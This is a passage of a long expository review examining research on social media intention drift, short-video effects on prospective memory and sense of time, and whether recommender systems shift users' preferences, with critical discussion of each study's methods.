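In sessions where people had said they wanted to communicate, only 37.3% of screenshots showed messaging. Another 20.5% showed recommended content, 13.3% showed posts from followed accounts and 7.4% showed comments. Searches, shared posts and miscellaneous screens made up the rest. Drift in the other direction was rare, with messaging in about 2% of screenshots when people had come to browse.

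Guo and colleagues write that people who meant to communicate turned to other activities over 60% of the time. That figure is a share of screenshots, not of visits, and long sessions produce more screenshots. Suppose ten people each spend one minute on messages, and one of them then scrolls for nine more minutes. Only one person in ten has turned to another activity, but 47% of the screenshots show something other than messaging.

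The researchers also counted sessions and found that, of 136 that began with an intention to communicate, 90 (66%) contained something other than messaging. This is weaker evidence of diversion than it may appear, because a single screenshot of anything else, including an advertisement or a notification screen, was enough to put a session in that group. Participants could also choose "communicate" when they wanted to interact through social networking in general, but only private messages counted as communication in the screenshots, so someone who opened Instagram to comment on her sister's photo and did only that could still be counted as having strayed.

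Labelling errors would raise the 66% figure further. The model recognised 15 of the 16 messaging screenshots in the test sample. If its errors are independent and occur at that rate, a minute of pure messaging, which produces 12 screenshots, has a 54% chance of containing at least one error. Real errors are probably less independent, and 16 examples are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even so, the true share of sessions with meaningful drift may be well below 66%.

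The figure also covers only the 136 sessions in which people had come to communicate, about a fifth of those analysed on the five apps. Guo and colleagues left out people who came for information or entertainment, because it was unclear which activities would have counted as a departure from their purpose. Ahmed and colleagues cite the study as showing drift in "about 60% of sessions", without mentioning this restriction.

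Drift was common in this group, by whatever measure, but people didn't mind it much.

| Intention and activity | Sessions | Mean regret (1–7) | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to communicate and only messaged | 46 | 2.87 | 3 |
| Meant to communicate but also did something else | 90 | 3.02 | 3 |
| Meant to browse social media | 181 | 3.95 | 5 |

The difference between the first two groups is statistically significant but small, at 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. People who came to browse and did so regretted it far more. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who opens an app to message a friend, and does so, may be satisfied with the visit even if she browses afterwards.

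That explanation is reasonable, but it shows that the measure doesn't separate people who did what they came to do from people who didn't. If Maya sends her arrival time at once and then watches axe videos for twenty minutes, her session goes in the second group. It also goes there if she never sends the time but opens her inbox at some point. Her friend on the platform would notice the difference, but the average regret score combines both cases.

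Time may matter more than the change of activity. One of Guo and colleagues' participants said that a session with 30 seconds of messaging and half an hour of other things was much more likely to end in regret. Ahmed and colleagues collected ratings after 1,445 social media sessions and found that regret was more closely related to staying longer than intended (a correlation of 0.48) than to the length of the session (0.20). However, they asked about intended time only afterwards, in the same short survey that asked about regret, so people who felt bad about a session might well have remembered intending a shorter one.

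### Does purpose fade during a visit?

An earlier study suggests that people lose their sense of purpose as a visit goes on. In *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018) logged 86,402 sessions of app use by 45 US adults over two weeks, and asked people why they were using the app in 9,318 of them. Of those asked as they opened an app, 65.6% had a specific goal, and the rest were browsing, exploring or passing the time. The share with a specific goal was 51.4% when people were asked partway through and 55.7% when they were asked at the end. Between the start and the end, it fell by 9.8 percentage points for social media and 7.9 for entertainment, but did not fall for productive tasks.

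This would be expected if feeds weakened people's intentions. But the researchers asked about each session only once, so they could not observe a person's purpose changing. They compared the start of some sessions with later points in others, and the two sets of sessions differed. People saw the later questions only if they had used the app for at least 15 seconds, but they could get the opening question even if they were about to check the weather and leave.

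Suppose people open apps 100 times. Thirty of these visits last less than 15 seconds, and people have a specific goal in 27 of them. The other 70 last longer, and people have a goal from beginning to end in 38 of them. People would report a goal in 65% of visits if asked at the start of every visit, but in 54% (38 out of 70) if asked at the end of only the longer ones. These figures are close to what the study reported, even though no one in the example lost their goal during a visit.

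The differences between types of use seem to favour real drift, since a fault in the sampling might have affected productive tasks as well. But quick, purposeful visits may be more common in some types of app use than in others. People also reported their type of use and their motive in the same set of questions, so a visit that began as messaging and turned into scrolling would count as communication if the questions came early and as social media if they came late. The results are consistent with drift but can't show how much of it there was.

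### Would the visit have drifted anyway?

Suppose Maya opens the app on a long journey. She has a message to send, but she is also bored and would have found something to watch whatever the app showed her first. Boredom would then explain both why she picked up the phone and why she stayed, and the feed would only be the most convenient way to pass the time.

Participants in several of these studies describe what Lukoff and colleagues call a "micro escape", a brief use of the phone to get away from boredom, stress or company. One man who worked in customer service used his phone to calm down after customers swore at him, and thought it helped. Another participant kept scrolling through Facebook when writing went badly, even though it never made them feel better. In the interviews by Ahmed and colleagues, people most often regretted sessions they had started to put off a task, and they knew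 at the time that they were avoiding something.

In cases like these, the diversion happened before the app opened. A student who opens Instagram to avoid an essay has abandoned the essay but kept to her visit intention. Reinecke and Hofmann (2016), in *Slacking Off or Winding Down?*, studied this wider kind of conflict, in which media use interferes with a person's other goals and obligations, using data on 1,094 episodes of media use from 215 people. Ahmed and colleagues report that the study found that more than half of social media sessions conflicted with other important goals. Even if that figure is right, it does not measure intention drift, because a student can neglect an essay for exactly as long as she planned to.

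Habit is another possible explanation. Schnauber-Stockmann, Meier and Reinecke (2018) asked 347 people to keep a 14-day diary about using television, computers and smartphones to put off tasks. In *Procrastination out of Habit?*, they report that automatic choices drove this use, and that strong media habits made such choices easier. People procrastinated with television long before personalised feeds existed, so habit may explain some of the behaviour that ranking systems appear to cause.

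Even if boredom brings Maya to the app, the endless supply of videos might keep her there. Measuring the feed's effect requires knowing how many people would still get diverted if the feed were different. Imagine that 100 people open an app to send a message and 66 of them end up browsing. If 50 would have browsed even if the app had opened on their inbox, the feed accounts for 16 of the diversions. If only 10 would have, it accounts for 56. An observational study would record 66 diversions in both cases, so it couldn't show how many the feed caused.

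Measuring may also change the result. Lukoff and colleagues asked about each session only once because they expected the interruption to distort whatever came after it. In the screenshot study, Guo and colleagues asked the question before recording, so they observed only people who had just stated a purpose. Some may have stuck to that purpose because the question had reminded them of it, or because they knew they would be looking at their own screenshots at eight that evening, which would make the study understate ordinary drift. Others may have picked "communicate" because it sounded better than "no specific goal", then browsed as they had always meant to, which would make the study overstate drift. The data cannot show which effect was larger.

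The samples are also small and skewed towards heavy users of these apps. Cho and colleagues accepted only people who used at least three of their four apps every day, and Ahmed and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates who used social media daily. Thousands of sessions do not make up for having few participants, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, one participant supplied 17% of the sessions.

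The new-tab experiment avoided most of these problems. The researchers changed the display on a schedule unrelated to anyone's mood, so boredom and habit should have been about equally common under all four versions, and nobody had to state an intention. But the experiment didn't include a feed or record what people had set out to do. Experiments that remove recommendations do involve a feed, but a direct test of diversion would also need to record each person's purpose. Researchers could ask people why they were opening an app, show them either the inbox or the feed at random, and then check how long each person stayed and whether those who came to send a message sent it. They could also leave a random half of the participants unasked and compare how long the two groups stayed, to measure the effect of the question itself.

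## How scrolling affects memory for intentions and the sense of time

Maya may have failed to send her message because she forgot to, even though she still knew when her train arrived. If so, the lapse was in her prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later while busy with something else. People rely on it to take medicine on time or to buy milk on the way home.

Most memory tests prompt people to search for an answer, but prospective memory has to work without a prompt, as Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*. Maya has to keep the intention available, recognise the right moment and stop what she is doing.

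Psychologists have two main explanations of why interruptions make this harder. One is that a goal fades from memory when a person stops working on it. The other is that some of her attention stays on the interruption after it ends. Short videos could have both effects. A new one may begin every fifteen seconds, and the audit of YouTube Shorts found that it often has nothing to do with the one before. Making sense of the new people and sounds each time leaves little attention for a message about a train.

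### Ten minutes of TikTok

Chiossi and colleagues tested this with 60 people aged 19 to 34. Strings of letters appeared on a screen, and participants pressed one key for a German word and another for a non-word. When the word for blue, purple or green appeared, they had to remember to press a special key for that colour instead. Each round had 16 colour words and 160 ordinary strings. Participants did one round, took a ten-minute break, which each of the four groups spent differently, and then did another round.

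| Break | Video | Frequent changes of subject | Participant's own feed | Memory for the colour keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest without screens | No | No | No | No significant change |
| Twitter | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No significant change |
| One YouTube video, chosen from ten | Yes | No | No | No significant change |
| TikTok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fell from 80% to 49% correct |

The TikTok group's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points. Chiossi and colleagues also describe this as a fall of almost 40%, measured relative to the starting level. No group became significantly worse at telling words from non-words, so general tiredness or carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

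The researchers' description of 49% as only slightly better than guessing seems too harsh. Participants had five keys, so pressing one at random would have been right 20% of the time. Someone who remembered that colours needed a special key, but not which one, would have been right a third of the time. The score also combines two kinds of lapse. Treating a colour word as an ordinary word is like forgetting to send a message, whereas pressing the wrong special key is more like sending it with the wrong arrival time.

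The TikTok break was the only one that combined video with frequent changes of subject, and the researchers suspect that this combination impaired memory for intentions. But it was also the only break with a personalised stream of videos. No group watched short videos in random order or from a feed personalised for someone else, so the experiment can't show whether recommendation added to the effect of the format.

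The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers assigned each person either to rest or to the app they already used most, so the TikTok group consisted of regular TikTok users. The rest group scored about 95% after the break, and its accuracy had been stable, so it was probably ahead of the TikTok group before the break too. The drop in the TikTok group's accuracy is therefore better evidence than the gap between the groups.

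Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, varied the pace of switching. They gave 45 people a similar task, with a break in the middle. During the break, one group could switch between short videos as often as they liked, another could switch only a limited amount, and a third watched no short videos. Prospective memory got worse after unlimited switching but improved after limited switching. This suggests that rapid switching matters more than the short videos themselves. However, the groups were small, and it is hard to see why limited switching should improve memory.

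If the effect depends on the pace of switching, better recommendations could help or hurt. Maya may swipe sooner when a feed predicts her tastes badly. A feed that predicts them well may keep her on each video longer, but it may also get her to watch more videos. Researchers could separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the format by giving half the participants their own feed and the other half somebody else's.

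In the TikTok experiment, someone told participants when to stop watching and return to the task. Maya has to remember her message while the videos are still playing, which is probably harder.

### Scrolling on autopilot

Keeping an intention in mind requires some awareness of oneself and the time, and people can lose both when they are absorbed. Psychologists use the term normative dissociation for ordinary states in which attention narrows so far that people stop noticing other thoughts, their surroundings or the passing of time. A driver, for example, may arrive home with no memory of the last few miles. "Normative" distinguishes these states from the dissociation involved in some mental disorders. People sometimes seek out such a state, for instance by watching a film, and sometimes enter it without meaning to, and they usually notice only afterwards.

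In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), Baughan, Zhang and colleagues studied this state in 43 Twitter users in the United States. For four weeks, participants read Twitter through Chirp, an app the researchers had built. After three minutes of use, and every fifteen minutes after that, a question appeared about how far they agreed that they were using Chirp "without really paying attention". Eighteen participants agreed at least once, and together they agreed 58 times.

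This question probably missed some cases. The researchers acknowledge that three minutes may be too soon for people to have become absorbed. The wording also fits someone scrolling absentmindedly better than someone engrossed in a long argument, who could truthfully say she was paying attention even if she had lost track of time.

In interviews, seven of 11 participants described some form of normative dissociation. One would "come back" and realise that two hours had gone by. Not everyone minded, and one participant compared time on Twitter to reading a book. Another liked to watch a few chosen YouTube channels over coffee, but the recommendations always offered something else. This person said, "What generally saves me is the calendar," which beeps when there is something to do and so makes up for a lapse in prospective memory.

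Participants used four versions of Chirp for a week each, in varying order. One version had no extra features. Another let people divide their feed into lists and marked where the tweets they had already seen began. A third showed usage statistics and asked every 20 minutes whether they wanted to continue, and the last had all of these features. People reported less dissociation when they read lists than when they read the home feed. They used the 20-minute question to leave the app 28 times, but in 22 of those cases they had already dismissed it at least once.

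These results are hard to interpret because Baughan and colleagues averaged each person's answers over a day. If someone reached the marker and also reported paying attention, the data don't show which happened first. The average dissociation ratings were also low, at 1.71 out of 5 with the lists and marker switched on and 1.45 with the statistics and time question, so there was little dissociation to reduce.

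Chirp's home feed showed tweets from followed accounts in chronological order, although the basic version also included some popular tweets. People therefore went on autopilot in a feed that wasn't ranked by predictions about them. A steady supply of new posts may be enough to cause this. If so, a recommendation system could make autopilot more likely without being necessary for it.

In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) tried to interrupt this kind of scrolling. They showed 30 students the same 30 posts in an invented app. Half could scroll freely, while the others had to choose a reaction or press "not interested" before each new post. Afterwards, the students saw 20 of these posts mixed with ten new ones and had to say which they had already seen.

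The researchers measured memory with *d′* ("d-prime"), which rises when people recognise more old posts and falls when they mistake more new posts for old ones. The group that had to react averaged 2.89, and the free-scrolling group averaged 1.20. These scores correspond to about 93% and 73% correct for someone who misses old posts as often as they mistake new posts for old ones.

However, the group that had to react also spent 8.67 minutes on the posts, compared with 3.33 for the others. That is about 17 seconds a post instead of 7, and people usually remember things better when they look at them for longer. Forgetting posts that don't interest you may also be sensible. The study measured memory for content, so it can't show whether reacting to posts would have helped anyone remember an errand. Of the 15 students who had to react, eight found it frustrating and only three wanted more apps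 to work this way.

### Staying longer than intended

People who describe being absorbed in a feed often mention lost time. One student interviewed by Ahmed and colleagues had opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that "suddenly two hours has passed by". Others had lost control of their time even though they knew, while scrolling, that they were spending longer than they had intended.

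Across the 1,445 sessions that the 21 participants rated, regret was linked more closely to overstaying than to session length. Sessions that overrun are often long, so Ahmed and colleagues estimated how strongly overstaying and length predicted regret, first separately and then together. Participants rated the time they spent against the time they had intended, from 1 ("much less") to 7 ("much more"), while software recorded the duration.

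| Predictors in the model | Coefficient for the gap | Coefficient for duration |
|---|---|---|
| Gap only | 0.76 | |
| Duration only | | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Taken separately, the gap predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did. When the model included both, the gap's coefficient hardly changed but duration's halved. So among sessions with the same reported gap, people regretted longer ones only slightly more. Maya might not regret an hour of axe videos on a free Sunday, but ten minutes might bother her if she had meant to stay for one.

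This comparison is somewhat biased against duration, which came from a log, whereas participants reported both the gap and their regret after the session. It would be fairer to ask people before they open the app how long they mean to stay, then calculate the gap from the log.

The gap also doesn't show that anyone misjudged the time. It averaged 4.19, barely above the midpoint of 4, so people typically felt that they had stayed about as long as they meant to. Ahmed and colleagues found that the median social media session lasted 94 seconds, against 20 seconds for other apps, and they connect this with losing one's sense of time. But people also knowingly spend longer on a film than on a weather forecast. A direct test would ask people how many minutes had passed and compare their answers with the logged times.

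Regret also seems to depend on what a session displaces. It was about 0.3 points higher for sessions between midnight and ten in the morning, after the researchers accounted for duration. They suggest these sessions competed with sleep. Regret was an estimated 0.18 points higher for sessions that came straight after a work app, but the data were also compatible with no difference.

An interruption can bring back a person's sense of time. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 84 people watch their own YouTube Shorts feed in a laboratory for up to half an hour. After every 20 videos, an app interrupted the feed for five seconds with live video of the viewer, a selfie, the viewer's name or a plain black screen. One participant noticed a reflection in the black screen, wondered how much time had passed and realised it had been 20 or 30 minutes.

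People who saw their name watched about 94 videos on average, compared with 54 to 61 in the other groups. But every group had interruptions, so the study can't show how much people would have watched without them. The groups also gave similar answers to a questionnaire about self-awareness, which casts some doubt on the researchers' explanation that seeing oneself made the difference.

### Is it flow?

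Some researchers attribute the appeal of social media to flow, a state of deep and effortless absorption. People are most likely to experience flow when a task matches their skill, has clear goals and lets them see how well they are doing, as when a musician plays a difficult but familiar piece. Flow can make people lose track of time, but they usually value the experience afterwards.

In *Flow on Social Media?*, Knierim, Schulz and colleagues (2026) asked 40 students in Germany, three times a day for five days, to list the activities that had put them in flow. The researchers didn't ask about social media in particular. Of 673 reports, only 14 (2.1%) concerned social media, and these came from eight people. Gaming accounted for 26 reports, and television and films for 19.

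The 2.1% is less striking given how little time the students spent on feeds. Their phones logged an average of 28 minutes a day in apps built mainly around feeds and videos, or about 3% of a sixteen-hour waking day. These apps' share of flow reports was only slightly smaller than their share of the students' time. The logs left out computers and televisions, so the true share of time may have been larger.

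People can be absorbed without being in flow. Knierim and colleagues suggest that feeds may produce "pseudo-flow", in which people become absorbed and lose track of time without a challenge or a clear goal. Pseudo-flow would fit what the Chirp users described, but the researchers did not measure it.

### Do short videos weaken attention?

The TikTok experiment tested people just after they had stopped watching, so it can't show whether months of short videos weaken attention more permanently. In *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report preliminary evidence that after watching short videos, people make less use of cues to prepare for what comes next, but a temporary effect like this would not establish lasting harm either.

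Surveys can cover longer periods by comparing heavy and light viewers. But if heavy viewers have poorer attention, the videos may not be the cause. People who find it hard to concentrate may prefer short videos, or something else, such as poor sleep, may affect both attention and viewing.

Suppose half of a group sleep badly, watch two hours of short videos a day and score 60 on an attention test, while the other half sleep well, watch one hour and score 80. Viewing and attention would be strongly correlated even if the videos had no effect. Questionnaires can add to the problem if they measure viewing by asking people whether they struggle to stop, which partly measures self-control.

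In the flow study, when students used social media more than they usually did, they reported fewer flow activities and felt less ready for mental work, a measure that combined mood, motivation and sleepiness. But students who used social media more overall felt readier on average than those who used it less. A survey that only compared students with each other would have missed the negative relationship within each student's week. Social media may not have caused that relationship, because students may reach for their phones when they are already too tired for anything harder.

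## How repeated recommendations change preferences

In January, a fifth of the videos Maya watches are about restoring old tools. By April, half are. We can't tell why from her viewing log. She may have liked these videos all along, and the system may have learned to recommend them. She may have come to like them more, which would be a preference shift. Or her taste may not have changed, and her feed may contain more tool videos because the platform has started to promote them.

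A researcher could tell these explanations apart by testing Maya outside the feed in both months, letting her choose from equal numbers of tool videos and other videos. The figures below are invented.

| What happened | Tool videos chosen in January test | Tool videos chosen in April test | Tool videos in viewing log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learned a fixed taste | 50% | 50% | 20%, then 50% |
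| Her taste changed | 20% | 50% | 20%, then 50% |
| Only the available choices changed | 20% | 20% | 20%, then 50% |

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that recommendations can become biased even if users' preferences never change. Researchers usually have only the last column, so they can easily mistake this bias for a change in taste.

### A small feedback loop

A user's feed and tastes can also change each other. The following loop illustrates this with invented rules that nobody has fitted to real users.

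Let *p* be Maya's taste for tool videos, measured as the share she would choose in the test outside the feed. The ranking system exaggerates this taste when it fills her feed, and her taste then moves one tenth of the way towards what she sees:

Share of feed = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

New taste = *p* + 0.1 × (share of feed − *p*)

If Maya starts with a taste of 0.60, tool videos get 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692 of her feed. That share is 0.092 higher than her taste, so her taste rises by about 0.009.

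| Round | Taste | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.709 |
| 2 | 0.619 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.871 |
| 20 | 0.862 | 0.975 |

Each step is small, but after twenty rounds a mild leaning has become a strong one and the feed shows her almost nothing else.

The loop requires both that the feed exaggerates Maya's taste and that her taste moves towards the feed. If the system gave tool videos a share equal to *p*, neither her taste nor the feed would change, however impressionable she was. If her taste were fixed at 0.60, the feed would stay at 0.692, and anyone reading her log would overestimate how much she likes tools. If she got bored and her taste moved one tenth of the way away from the feed, her taste would fall to 0.591 after one round and keep drifting towards an even split. The same ranking rule can therefore strengthen or weaken a taste, depending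 on how people respond to repetition.

Many simulations assume the change in preferences they are supposed to study. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool for researchers, has an option that moves a user's tastes towards each item the user chooses. A simulation with this option switched on can show how much people's tastes would shift if they responded this way, but not whether they do.

Facebook researchers Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) similarly assumed, in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, that people drift slightly towards recommendations they already favour and away from others. They showed that, under this assumption, preferences never settle unless something outside the feedback loop between user and recommender intervenes. In their simulations, the effect was weaker when the system chose items more randomly instead of sticking closely to its top-scoring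 ones.

They also ran a test on a real video recommender, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. These users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%. This suggests that the earlier feed had not been giving them what they found most engaging. But the researchers report only exposure and engagement, so the test can't show whether anyone's taste had drifted.

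### Why a system might gain by changing tastes

In the small loop, the system has nothing to gain from the change in Maya's taste. A system trained for long-run engagement might.

Suppose Maya would spend six minutes a day watching a feed that suits her present tastes. If the feed shows her celebrity feuds instead, she watches for four minutes a day for the first two days, then comes to like them and watches for eight minutes a day. A system trained to maximise each day's viewing will keep to her present tastes, because six minutes is more than four. But over ten days, her present tastes yield 60 minutes of viewing and the feuds yield 72, so a system trained to maximise the ten-day total will show her the feuds.

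To change users' preferences, a recommendation system only has to learn which sequences of recommendations tend to be followed by more viewing. It doesn't need any concept of taste, and nobody at the company has to intend the change.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* why some tastes would be more profitable than others. The platform may have more content that suits those tastes, or people who hold them may watch more. These people may also be more predictable, which makes it easier to pick something they will choose. Systems that optimize only for the next click can shift tastes too, but their training doesn't reward them for the later benefits of doing so.

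To estimate such shifts before a company releases a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences, and a formula for how people choose predicts a choice from that estimate. Training adjusts the estimates until the predictions match the real choices. The researchers can then pair the model with an unreleased recommender. The recommender offers a list, the simulated user picks an item, the model updates its estimate of her preferences, and the cycle repeats.

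To decide which changes are bad without trying to define good and bad tastes, Carroll and colleagues choose two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the preferences a user started with, and the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the second "natural preference shifts". The further a recommender takes people from these reference points, the more suspicious it looks.

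Researchers can penalise shifts in users' preferences by training the system on the sum of three scores. Suppose the feuds are worth 8 to Maya now that she has acquired a taste for them, but would have been worth 1 to her in January, and 2 if she had spent the same months with a random feed. These scores add up to 11. A mixed feed that scores 6, 5 and 5 has a total of 16, so the system would recommend it instead. Ordinary engagement training would have favoured the feuds because it counts only the first score.

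The researchers tested this on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. The table gives the average totals when the system trained directly on these users.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Trained for the next choice | Trained for the long run | Trained for the long run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
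| Their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-run training produced 31% more engagement than training for the next choice, but by their original preferences, users would have found the recommended items worthless. The penalty largely fixed this, but it reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the system trained only for the next choice. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

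The method also worked when the researchers trained the system on their learned model instead of on the simulated users. The model overestimated the unpenalised system's total, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the penalised system well ahead.

All these results come from simulations, because Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true preferences to check their estimates, and nobody has that information about real people. They also designed the simulation to reveal the incentive to shift preferences, by making users more predictable when they had certain tastes. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn to shift preferences when doing so increases its reward, but not how often that is the case on a real platform.

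The random feed is a debatable standard too. If a good recommender introduced Maya to woodworking and she loved it for the rest of her life, the method would penalise the change because a random feed would probably not have caused it. The researchers accept this drawback in order to be cautious. Whether a taste acquired this way can be her own is a separate, philosophical question.

### Measuring drift in simulated users

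*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) proposes two other measures for testing a recommender before release. In its simulations, users sometimes ignore the recommendations and pick from the whole catalogue. Otherwise they pick from the recommended list, guided either by the system's scores or by their own tastes. Each user makes 100 successive choices, and the researchers repeat this 50 times to map where the recommendations tend to lead.

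In their example, items are either harmful or neutral. The Algorithmic Drift Score uses the chance that a random walk through a user's map ends on a harmful item. Suppose this chance is 0.8 if the walk starts on a harmful item and 0.5 if it starts on a neutral one. The score multiplies these two chances, then subtracts the product of the chances of ending on a neutral item:

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3

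A positive score means that the paths lead towards harmful items, and a negative score means that they lead away. With two categories, the score equals the sum of the chances of ending on a harmful item from each starting point, minus 1. The score measures where a user is likely to end up, which may be no different from where she began. For example, a user whose walks end on harmful items 70% of the time from either starting point scores 0.4, even if 70% of what she watched beforehand was also harmful.

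The second measure, Delta Target Consumption, does compare the harmful share of a user's history before and after the simulation. Suppose 20 of the 100 items in the history are harmful, and the simulation adds 100 more, of which 50 are harmful. The harmful share of the combined history is 35%, a rise of 15 percentage points. This understates the change in what the user now watches, which is 50% harmful, because the measure still counts the old items.

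The paper describes both as measures of changing preferences, but the simulated users' consumption changes while their tastes stay the same, as in the third row of Maya's table. A company could still use the measures to detect when a recommender leads people towards harmful material. The 2025 version of *Algorithmic Drift* tests them on real-world datasets as well as synthetic ones, but still simulates how users move from item to item.

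### Has Amazon made it harder to change tastes?

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) looked for signs of preference control in about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Rystrøm tested whether it had become harder over time for readers to show the system that they had lost interest in a category, such as thrillers.

The study uses Barrier-to-Exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury introduced in 2019. For each period, it adds up a reader's ratings in a category, giving more weight to books that fit the category well. It then sets a normal range of two standard deviations either side of the reader's recent average. A reader counts as changing preference when her total goes from above this range to below it. The barrier is the sum of the totals in between.

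If a reader's thriller totals fall from 10 to 9, 8 and then 7, her barrier is 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34. If she drops out after a single total of 10, her barrier is 10.

Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years, after accounting for how many books people rated and for differences between readers and categories. We would expect this growth if Amazon had made its customers' tastes harder to change, but the measure can't show that Amazon was responsible. A reader who slowly tires of thrillers will have a high barrier even if she never sees a recommendation. The data contain no recommendations, and Rystrøm had no similar bookseller without a recommender to compare with Amazon.

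The sample is also highly selected. Rystrøm kept only people with more than 20 ratings, then only those who had changed preference according to the measure, which left 50,626 of about 15 million users. This excludes anyone who wanted to leave a category but never managed to, and those people would be the clearest victims of a real barrier. Rystrøm acknowledges that the study does not provide conclusive evidence.

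### The sleep reminders that kept people up

A randomised experiment can show that a change in the feed caused a change in behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses one from a large Chinese short-video platform, where 28 celebrities had recorded friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform gave these videos a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. The researchers sampled 200,000 users who were active on the first day, half from the bonus group and half from the control group.

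The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. People in the bonus group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. The paper's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 13.9% to 15.5% for night use and 1.8% to 2.5% for total use. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each person's eight days were separate observations. An analysis with one observation per person gives similar estimates with wider intervals: 13.8% (12.0% to 15.6%) for night use and 2.1% (1.2% to 2.9%) for total use.

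Night use was still 6.9% higher one week after the campaign ended and 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, although the difference was not significant at the 5% level in three of those weeks. From the seventh week, the difference in total use was no longer detectable.

Only 18.5% of the bonus group received a reminder, a single video of less than thirty seconds, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in night use between the groups, they raised it by about 93% among the people who saw one because of the experiment.

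Luo and colleagues think the video mattered mainly because of what the system learned from it. Suppose a user's taste for celebrity videos is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the system estimates it at 0.5. The system shows her few such videos, so she has few chances to reveal her stronger taste. When the campaign shows her one, she responds, and the system raises its estimate to 0.85. The researchers define match quality as 1 minus the squared gap between the user's taste and the feed, so it rises from 0.84 to 0.9975. She watches more, and continues to do so after the campaign because the system keeps its new estimate.

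Some of the evidence supports this. The feed's composition changed for weeks after the bonus ended, and the categories that gained tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already saw often. Use of live streams, which a different system selects, did not change, so it is less likely that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the platform.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.04%, while games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%. If the system had discovered an unmet taste for celebrities, celebrity videos would probably have gained more. The researchers also argue that the feed changed most for people who had seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

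People may have watched more because the system found a taste it had been neglecting and the feed suited them better. Or the system may have become better at keeping them awake, defeating a campaign meant to help them sleep. Both could be true of Maya, who might enjoy the new videos at two in the morning and still wish she had been asleep by midnight.

The experiment can't show how often this happened, because nobody measured users' goals, sleep or wellbeing. Some people using the app at 3 a.m. may work nights and not want to sleep then. The researchers' evidence for better matching is that people watched more, which in the two-selves model could equally reflect impulse. They also don't disclose the average length of night use, so the 14.75% can't be converted into minutes of lost sleep.

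The reminders may have worked for a few people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the experiment, the bonus group used it about 2% less at night than the control group, though this difference was only marginally significant.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone's taste changed. The researchers assume in their model that tastes are fixed and the system gradually learns them, but the same viewing records could come from people who acquired a new taste or a habit of staying up. To test the researchers' explanation, a platform could show reminders to all users but let the system learn only from the responses of a random half of them. If the extra viewing lasted only in that half, the system's learning would be the cause. Asking people beforehand when they wanted to be asleep would show whose goals the extra viewing interfered with.

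### Changed tastes or changed beliefs?

Even the test outside the feed can make learning look like a change in taste. Maya's choices depend on what she expects to enjoy as well as on what she would actually enjoy. If she had not yet seen a tool restoration video by January, she might have ignored them then and chosen them in April, after the feed had shown her what they were like, even though her taste had stayed the same.

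*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users whose tastes never change but who don't know how much they will like something until they try it. Suppose Maya expects a value of 0 from each of four videos, then watches one about axes and values it at 0.5. In a version of the model where the effect on her expectations halves with each step away from the video she watched, she now expects 0.25 from videos about knives and chairs, which are one step away, and 0.125 from one about bridges, which is two steps away. She therefore picks knives or chairs next.

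Over many repetitions, this narrows what people watch even without recommendations. In the simulation, recommendations made each user's viewing more varied by telling them about good items elsewhere. But they also sent different users to the same items, which made users more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar pattern, in which individuals explore more while overall demand becomes more concentrated. A narrowing viewing history is therefore poor evidence that a recommender has narrowed someone's taste.

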